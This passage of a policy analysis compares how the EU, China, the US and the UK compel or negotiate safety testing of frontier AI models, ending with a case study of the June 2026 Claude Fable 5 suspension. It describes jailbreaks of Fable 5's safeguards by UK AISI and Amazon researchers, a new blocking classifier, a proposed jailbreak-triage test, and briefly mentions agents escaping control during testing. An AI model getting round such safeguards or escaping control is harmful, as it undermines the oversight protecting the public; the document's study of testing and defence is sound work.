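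A better argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources similarly say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to explain how a duty about development fits with an exemption for development, and the courts may have to decide. The argument is easier to make against a company that already sells a model with systemic risk in Europe, because the Act plainly applies to that company.

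The exemption is one example of a broader complaint that Europe acts only after a model is released. Some Members of the European Parliament warned that EU rules were inadequate for models such as Mythos. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, pointed to its coming powers to request information and access models, according to Agence Europe. The office will be able to use those powers to test a model, but providers don't have to wait for a test before release.

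The EU AI Act gives officials some early warning. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks once its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or once it knows that the model will, so the notice can come during training. The Commission could then use interim measures to stop a release, but only with evidence of a breach, which would be hard to collect on a model that officials had never seen.

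### Speed, secrets and cost

Slowness may be the most practical problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, the first requests went out in late August, and in December the Commission was still assessing replies. UK AISI, which had no power to compel anyone, published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. A European evaluation that began in January could easily produce results about a model that customers no longer use.

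The Commission can shorten some of this by keeping a standing list of experts, skipping the optional dialogue, setting short deadlines, and investigating a systemic risk without first exhausting its document requests. A finding about weak containment or poor monitoring would also stay relevant for later models, because companies tend to reuse the same procedures. But these powers don't supply testers, and The Next Web counted only 36 people in the unit that evaluates advanced models.

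Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. Weights and source code are among a developer's most valuable assets, and testers who hold copies become another target for thieves. If the Commission also orders the provider to stop logging, the provider loses one way to notice a theft.

The rules protect secrets mostly through duties of confidentiality. Experts must keep what they see secret and maintain security protocols, and the Commission must assess those protocols before appointing them. When a company faces a fine and the case file contains another company's secrets, normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the unredacted version. These rules would help after a careless disclosure, but less against a skilled hacker. Limiting access is better protection. The regulation requires access to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and many tests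 need only an API and a version of the model with its safeguards off, so the weights could stay with the developer.

The law firm Orrick warned in 2024 that the AI Act's phrase "any additional information" could lead to burdensome requests. In competition cases, the Commission has used similar wording to demand hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts, according to the firm's analysis on JD Supra, *The EU AI Act*. Under the AI Act, a provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the structured dialogue may help narrow a request. The burden also falls mainly on large companies that should already have most of the safety documents. A smaller provider with a model just over the systemic-risk threshold would have more reason to complain.

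President Trump has also put pressure on the EU. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law, he accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. The companies were more polite. In August, OpenAI said it had worked closely with the Commission on the Act, and Google said it would meet all applicable rules, The Next Web reported. A company that wants to resist may find it easier to let the American government object on its behalf.

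### China's assessment before release

China requires a security assessment before the public can use some generative AI services, which the AI Act does not. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research that stays inside a company or institute. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out the assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This requirement covers most general chatbots.

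The provider does the main testing itself or hires an outside body to do it. The provider then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which reviews them and can prompt the model itself before the national office decides. The state controls the release but relies heavily on tests the provider ran or paid for.

Unlike the AI Act, the Chinese system has numerical pass marks. They come from TC260-003, a technical document issued in February 2024. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, became a national standard in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model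 must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

These tests mostly check content. Under the 2024 document, providers are supposed to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or be misused to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no capability test or pass mark for these risks. A model could meet every numerical requirement and still be able to break into a company's network if someone removed its safeguards.

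## Asking for an evaluation by agreement in the United States and the United Kingdom

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a law that let officials order a test of a frontier model. Both governments instead test models with the developers' agreement. The United States does this in two ways. CAISI has agreements with five companies, and Executive Order 14409 created a separate review in which the NSA has the main role.

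### CAISI's agreements with five developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that these originally covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that by then CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Those priorities come partly from America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gives CAISI the lead in assessing models for national security risks.

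The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after release. A test before release is more useful to the developer, which can still retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards or delay its release. A test afterward can be used to examine a new jailbreak, or to measure what the model can do once people have built better tools around it. For capability tests, developers often supply a version with reduced safeguards or none.

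Some testing can take place in classified settings. Testers may need secret information to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is accurate, and in those cases neither the questions nor the answers can pass through the developer's ordinary computers.

CAISI also convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which began in November 2024 with experts from bodies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI's staff know how to get a model to perform well, but they may need a weapons scientist from another agency to judge whether its answer would work.

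NIST's announcement leaves out the terms that would matter most in a dispute. It gives no notice period, no minimum testing time and no procedure for when a developer refuses a test. It mentions "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that the developer decides what to do about a bad result.

Both sides gain from the arrangement. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said CAISI adds technical, scientific and national security expertise to the company's own testing. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that CAISI has fewer staff and less computing power than the big companies, and that the partnerships could help.

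The five companies do not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware described them as every major frontier lab in the United States. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a new Commerce Secretary could probably change its work without asking Congress. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as CAISI's director in April 2026 after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

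Citing two anonymous former officials, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

A developer's agreement with CAISI is also hard to separate from its other dealings with the US government. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. In May, Anthropic had a newly renegotiated testing agreement while two lawsuits were still unresolved. A company in this position may accept a test partly to avoid making a bad relationship worse, so calling the test "voluntary" slightly overstates the company's freedom to refuse.

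### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The second route followed the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026. In early May, the press reported that the White House was considering a compulsory review of models before release. Trump then cancelled a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes the review voluntary. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set it up:

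1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold for a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. The NSA director decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
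3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property apply.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

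The period in the third step is at most 30 days, counted back from the release to trusted partners, and the public may get the model later. Press accounts often describe this step as 30 days before release, which is slightly wrong. A developer that offered two days would be within the terms. Section 3 doesn't require the developer to wait for the government's findings or to fix anything.

The inclusion of trusted partners explains much of the order's purpose. A model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities can help defenders fix them if the defenders get the model before attackers do. Section 2 of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might need this help. So the review is partly a way to distribute a useful tool, and an official could consider it a success even if it never stopped a release.

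The review covers cyber capability only. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements are broader and include biological and chemical risks. But the order gives the Commerce Department only a small role. Officials consult it, through NIST, when they design the process, but it isn't among those the NSA director consults about a particular model.

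Section 3 of Trump's order ends with a clause saying it cannot be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted Fable 5 using export controls, which rest on other laws. The Next Web has argued that, despite the clause, the secret benchmarks and the preview period create a "de facto gating mechanism".

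A developer that disagrees with a designation has little recourse under the order itself, which creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The developer can decline to take part or try to persuade the NSA that a classified test produced the wrong result.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Rozen (2026) confirmed in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the tests measure hacking ability, but the official did not immediately explain the metrics or how the government would report results.

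White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff also attended and that the discussions covered open-source models. Three people familiar with the talks told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would share its details only with participating companies.

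The White House has given no public reason for the secrecy. The order requires the benchmarking process to be classified, and there is a good argument for that: a published cyber benchmark would show rivals what the NSA considers dangerous and let developers train for the test. The order does not say whether the government should publish the rest of the framework. It is harder to see how rivals would benefit from knowing the confidentiality rules, the timetable or the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

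As of 10 September, the framework was still confidential. CBS News pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public knows only what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that his company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

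On 6 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had asked officials about the industry's influence on the document. Three days later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the order because the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also objected that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, so a company that fails to get early access can't tell why.

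The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and cleared staff, and restrictions on outside work mean they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would protect the review well from developers' influence, but less well from pressure inside government, because the Defense Department would appoint the assessors and the NSA is part of that department.

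On 4 October, Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, so its deadline is the start of February 2027. Clayton has talked mostly about incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that the force is considering making incident reports compulsory.

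The force's publicly described tasks don't include testing models or running the framework. Under its charter, the force is to find ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Congress would probably have to pass a law to create a general power to order tests, so the force could only recommend one.

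The administration has meanwhile encouraged private testing. In late September, executives of six companies, this time including Meta, signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that this signalled no regulation for now. CAISI, under its newest name, has also kept working with the NSA and CISA. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the voluntary practices the three published on 16 October for handling AI agents that escape control during training or testing.

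### How Britain gets access without a statute

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A British government department can hire researchers, buy computing power and sign agreements with companies without a special law, but it needs one to make a company hand over a model. The institute therefore depends on the promises developers made at Bletchley and on its later arrangements with each of them.

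In April 2024, five months after the summit, Politico reported that most large developers had still not let the institute test their models before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them.

Developers cooperate partly because the British institute gives them skilled testing at little cost, and they can tell customers and governments that someone else has examined the model. Altman has said that close engagement with the American and British institutes will become more important as models grow more capable. It also helps that the British institute has a larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI, which receives only $10 million a year, according to AP.

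If a developer refuses, the institute can still test the version on public sale as a customer, within the terms of service. If the developer has published the model's weights, the institute can download the model and may be able to remove the safeguards itself. But it can't test an unreleased model on the company's own servers without the company's agreement. Ministers could complain in public or threaten to legislate, but either would strain a relationship the institute needs for access to the next model.

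The American framework may complicate British access to models. An American developer that joins the framework chooses its early partners together with the US government, so UK AISI might have to wait for a model it would previously have received directly. When Axios asked whether foreign governments could count as trusted partners, the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the King's Speech that July restated the aim less firmly. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that the government had delayed the bill,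 partly to align with the Trump administration. In December 2026, the institute still had no power to compel a test.

Kyle's plan combined arm's-length status for the institute with a duty on developers, though either change could be made without the other. Arm's-length status would make it harder for a minister to redirect the institute or suppress a finding, but wouldn't give it access to more models. The duty would give it that access and let it set the terms of a test, such as which version it receives and how long it has.

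The main argument against a duty is that the institute might lose some of the cooperation it already gets. Engineers who now talk freely to its researchers might send everything through their lawyers if the same researchers could have the company fined. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the enforcement powers to a separate regulator and leaving the testing to the institute. A second problem, which is harder to fix, is that most of the developers are American, and a company that disliked the British rules could release its model in Britain late or not at all.

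### Agreements compared with a legal duty

The obvious comparison is the European Union's power to order a test, which the AI Office had not yet publicly used.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI's arrangements | EU AI Act, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Those of five developers | Those above a secret threshold, if the developer takes part | Those whose developers agree | General-purpose models, with wider investigations of those with systemic risk |
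| Dangers | National security, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber only | Mainly cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime | Systemic risks and breaches of the Act |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release | Mainly once the model is on the EU market |
| Legal penalty for refusing | None announced | None | None | A fine |

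An evaluation under an existing agreement is usually faster than one required by law, because the engineers know each other, the confidentiality terms are in place, and nobody has to write a legal decision before the test starts. Comparing Britain's quick results on GPT-6.2 Astra with the European Commission's slow inquiry overstates the difference, though, because OpenAI had chosen to take part in the British test, while the Commission was asking about possible breaches of the law. Agreements can also take a long time to reach. About 20 months passed between CAISI's first two agreements and its next three.

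Voluntary agreements and the AI Act produce different kinds of information. A developer that doesn't expect punishment may be more willing to show an unfinished model or admit that a safeguard works badly, but it can also leave out what it wants to keep private, and the government may never know. Under the AI Act, a misleading answer can lead to a fine, so the written record should be more complete but also more guarded. Neither approach guarantees that the public learns anything. In June 2026, press reports including Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described limits on what CAISI could publish.

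A legal duty covers more developers than voluntary testing because it also applies to reluctant companies and to new ones that no institute has approached yet. Voluntary testing tends to reach the developers that take safety most seriously, or have the most to gain from appearing to, while companies with weak safeguards have more reason to stay away. The five American agreements cover most of the best-known models, so the gap may be small today, but it would grow if smaller developers caught up or one of the five developers withdrew.

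The US and UK arrangements differ most from the EU's when someone reports a danger after a model's release. Suppose a researcher shows that a model already on sale gives accurate help with a dangerous pathogen, and officials want to test it without its safeguards. The executive order wouldn't help, because its review covers hacking and takes place before release. CAISI's agreements allow tests after release, and UK AISI could also ask to test the model, but the published terms don't oblige the company to accept. By contrast, the EU's AI Office could require access under Article 92 and fine the company for refusing.

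Governments without that power can still put pressure on a company by ending their purchases from it, warning the public or, in the American case, imposing export controls. These tools are severe and imprecise. An official who can't order a modest test may have to choose between accepting the company's word and restricting the whole product, as the government did with Fable 5 in June.

### Bills in Congress

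Some American lawmakers want to give CAISI a basis in law. In 2024 a Senate committee approved one such proposal, the Future of AI Innovation Act, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress. Tom's Hardware wrote in May 2026 that lawmakers had introduced draft legislation but none had passed. A statute could give the unit fixed duties and make it harder for an administration to close or redirect it. Testing would remain voluntary, though, unless the statute also placed duties on developers.

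Other bills would make testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without complying.

A more recent proposal, the American AI Security Act, would build on the NSA's existing role. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and release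 plans. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats, which would close the largest gap in the executive order.

The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, so this would be close to the licensing that the executive order disclaims. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed NSA could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

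Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is probably right about tests that need secret information. But many safeguard tests don't need it, and outside firms could do those without adding to the NSA's workload.

According to MeriTalk, the bill ties the review to a model's release or substantial modification. It might not help with a report about an unchanged model already on sale, which is the case where an agreement is weakest.

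By mid-November the bill was with the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. If it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Gottheimer and Lawler would have to reintroduce it.

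## From report to re-test in the Claude Fable 5 case

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use. Journalists and Anthropic have documented the case in unusual detail, but almost all the technical figures come from the company, and much of the government's side comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

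### Testing before the launch

Several outside bodies tested Fable 5 before its release on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviews what Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card. It reports that UK AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement if the jailbreak worked only for some requests. Still, readers of the system card had little reason to be surprised when another skilled team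 got past the safeguards a few days later.

Anthropic had told American officials the release date several times and they had not objected, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials had also made clear that the release would be the first test of Executive Order 14409, several sources said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. President Trump had signed the order only a week earlier, and the review it promised did not exist yet.

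Relations between the White House and Anthropic were already bad. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before, after learning that an organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. So some officials wanted a restriction before anyone had reported a bypass, which makes it harder to tell how much difference the bypass report made.

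### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon first told Anthropic how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

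*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a different version from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Axios, at least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House then had the NSA check Amazon's finding, and the agency concluded that people could remove the guardrails.

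The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not describe the threat. Another source told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be partly true. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, and an official who thought the bypass was dangerous could easily have heard that as a refusal.

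Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before the company gave Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. American export law treats giving technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic wrote that evening that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a bypass. Users had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

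Amazon's finding may not have been the White House's only reason for acting. A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The evidence for this suspicion is unknown, and Anthropic says officials never raised it with the company. The Economist had also just published a second-hand remark by the NSA's director that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Once and Future Fable 4* argues that people in government, among others, read too much into the remark.

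If officials were mainly worried about Chinese access, no test of Fable 5's safeguards could have reassured them. They would have needed Anthropic's records of who had used the models.

### The joint examination

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, and security researchers say nobody knows how to build those. In an open letter described in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, more than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding software flaws. By 18 June, according to Politico, Anthropic and the government were discussing a more realistic aim, a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

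To support its argument about weaker models, Anthropic tested older and rival models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration.

Outsiders have partly backed this up. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, the capabilities in the report were by all accounts not cutting-edge.

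However, Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and Anthropic also picked the comparison models and ran the tests. Its post doesn't give the number of attempts, so "could" may mean anything from rare to reliable success.

The administration also described the bypass in far more alarming terms than Anthropic did. Officials told Fox Business that it opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos, Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says it exposed no ability unique to Mythos. A test could settle the disagreement, but neither side has published one that would let outsiders decide.

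### The new filter and CAISI's tests

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report and says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic claimed only "over 99%". The figure applies only to that technique. Someone trying to misuse the model would vary the technique, and Anthropic has not said how well the classifier blocks variations.

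Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but hasn't said how much more often. Even a small increase could affect many programmers. Suppose, for illustration, that Fable 5 receives a million coding requests a day and that 100 of them are attempts to use the technique. A filter that stops 99 of those attempts and wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of everything else would interrupt about 5,000 harmless requests a day.

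The classifier may also have added little safety. When it blocks a request, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If the company's comparison is right, the classifier mostly moves the work to another model. Anthropic soon relaxed the rule for Claude Opus 5, whose July system card describes the same safeguards as Fable 5's, except that they permit some work on vulnerabilities in source code. Opus 5 is substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds, so looser rules are less risky for that model.

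Jacobs confirms in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that CAISI examined both the original and the revised safeguards during the talks. But CAISI does not appear to have published its own account, so outsiders can't tell how long the tests took, which attacks the testers tried, or whether CAISI accepted the comparison with other models. If CAISI found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic says, the case for the shutdown looks weak. The government has never publicly addressed this.

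Lutnick's public statement mentioned analysis and approval but no results. According to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*, he wrote in a letter to Anthropic, seen by Reuters, that the company had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

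On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, to a short list of organisations that officials could check much more easily than they could check the public.

### What a comparison test could have settled

By the evening of 12 June, officials had a report from a credible company, the NSA's reported confirmation that the bypass worked, and calls from several other firms. They do not seem to have known whether the bypass gave an attacker anything new. In terms of the triage procedure described earlier, they had established that the claim was reproducible but not whether the problem was specific to this model.

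It is unclear whether they asked CAISI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI when members asked who had done the analysis. He may have meant that CAISI tested the bypass before the letter went out, or only that assessing models is CAISI's job. Kessler also confirmed that there was no interagency review. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary export licence applications, but the bureau doesn't need their approval to privately inform a company that it needs a licence.

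A useful comparison test would have had three parts:

1. **Repeat the bypass.** Testers run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5 many times and record how often they work.
2. **Give the same task to other models.** Anthropic was already claiming on 12 June that other public models could do it without any bypass. Officials could have checked this over the weekend.
3. **Try the technique on harder tasks.** Testers pick attacks that Mythos 5 can carry out and weaker models can't, and see whether the bypass gets Fable 5 to help with them.

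Once testers had the prompts, the repeat runs and the comparison would probably have taken a day or two. The harder tasks would have taken longer, because testers have to adapt the technique and a failure might only mean they didn't try hard enough. UK AISI needed days to extend its own jailbreak to agentic work, so about a week seems realistic. If the technique had worked on the harder tasks, the suspension would have been easy to defend; otherwise, Anthropic could have fixed a minor flaw while the model stayed online.

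CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process much like this. They would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and grade it on how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain it. Anthropic is drafting a similar scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It covers what an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks the technique works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easy the technique is to find. Amazon's finding would probably get a low grade on either scale if Anthropic's comparison is right. The proposals differ more on who does the grading. A developer would use Anthropic's scale to decide its own response, and a developer with a new product on sale has an obvious reason to grade leniently.

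There is a serious case for what the government did. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and several companies reportedly got around its safeguards within three days. Officials appear to have reasoned that foreign adversaries could do the same, according to @IT's *「危険なAI」の証拠はあったのか？* (2026). If the bypass had opened up all of Mythos's abilities, a few days would have been enough for irreversible attacks on banks or power companies. The government could reverse a suspension at any time. Because a suspension would do so much less harm than such attacks, even a low probability of them was enough to justify a restriction.

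This justifies the first weekend much better than the following two weeks. Officials could have had the basic comparison by about 15 June, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted until the end of the month. A milder measure was also possible. According to Jacobs, Anthropic sent certain risky prompts to a less capable model as a stopgap at some point before the new classifier. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. If that is true, the company shares the blame for the first night, though 90 minutes is very little time to evaluate a threat that nobody has described.

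The shutdown also caused harm. The MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Security teams lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government. People who find bypasses may also become more careful about reporting them. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

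### GPT-5.6 and the licensing dispute

The government treated OpenAI's next model differently. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small set of approved customers, after a request from the government. Press reports on 8 July said the government had cleared the model for wider release, so the limited stage lasted about 12 days.

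Two weeks before the preview, an administration official said that no other model on the market raised the same concern as Mythos, but that any model at its level or above would need to go through the administration first. GPT-5.6 looks like an early application of that rule. The sequence was better than with Fable 5, because the restriction came before general release and no customer lost a service they depended on. But the public evidence doesn't show what the government tested or what persuaded it to clear the model. The executive order's benchmarks were not due until August.

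Axios described the episode as a request, while AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* called it the government's decision to restrict access. People similarly disagree about whether the United States now has a licensing system for frontier models.

A person familiar with the Fable 5 decision told Axios that "this is a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to cross the White House. Kessler's testimony supports this view, because it attaches a threat to the executive order's voluntary path. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow that path.

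The administration presents the Fable 5 controls as an exception. Sacks wrote that officials had acted reluctantly and wanted the model generally available again as soon as possible, and others called the controls a last resort. By this account, the government dealt with one flaw in one product and lifted the controls once the company had fixed it. OpenAI, at least formally, could have declined the request.

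The letter imposed a licence requirement for foreign users of Fable 5 that in practice covered everyone. It is less clear whether the government could do this again to a company that fought back. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". It relied on powers that Congress never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. It might also conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The controls ended in a negotiated settlement, which left those questions open.

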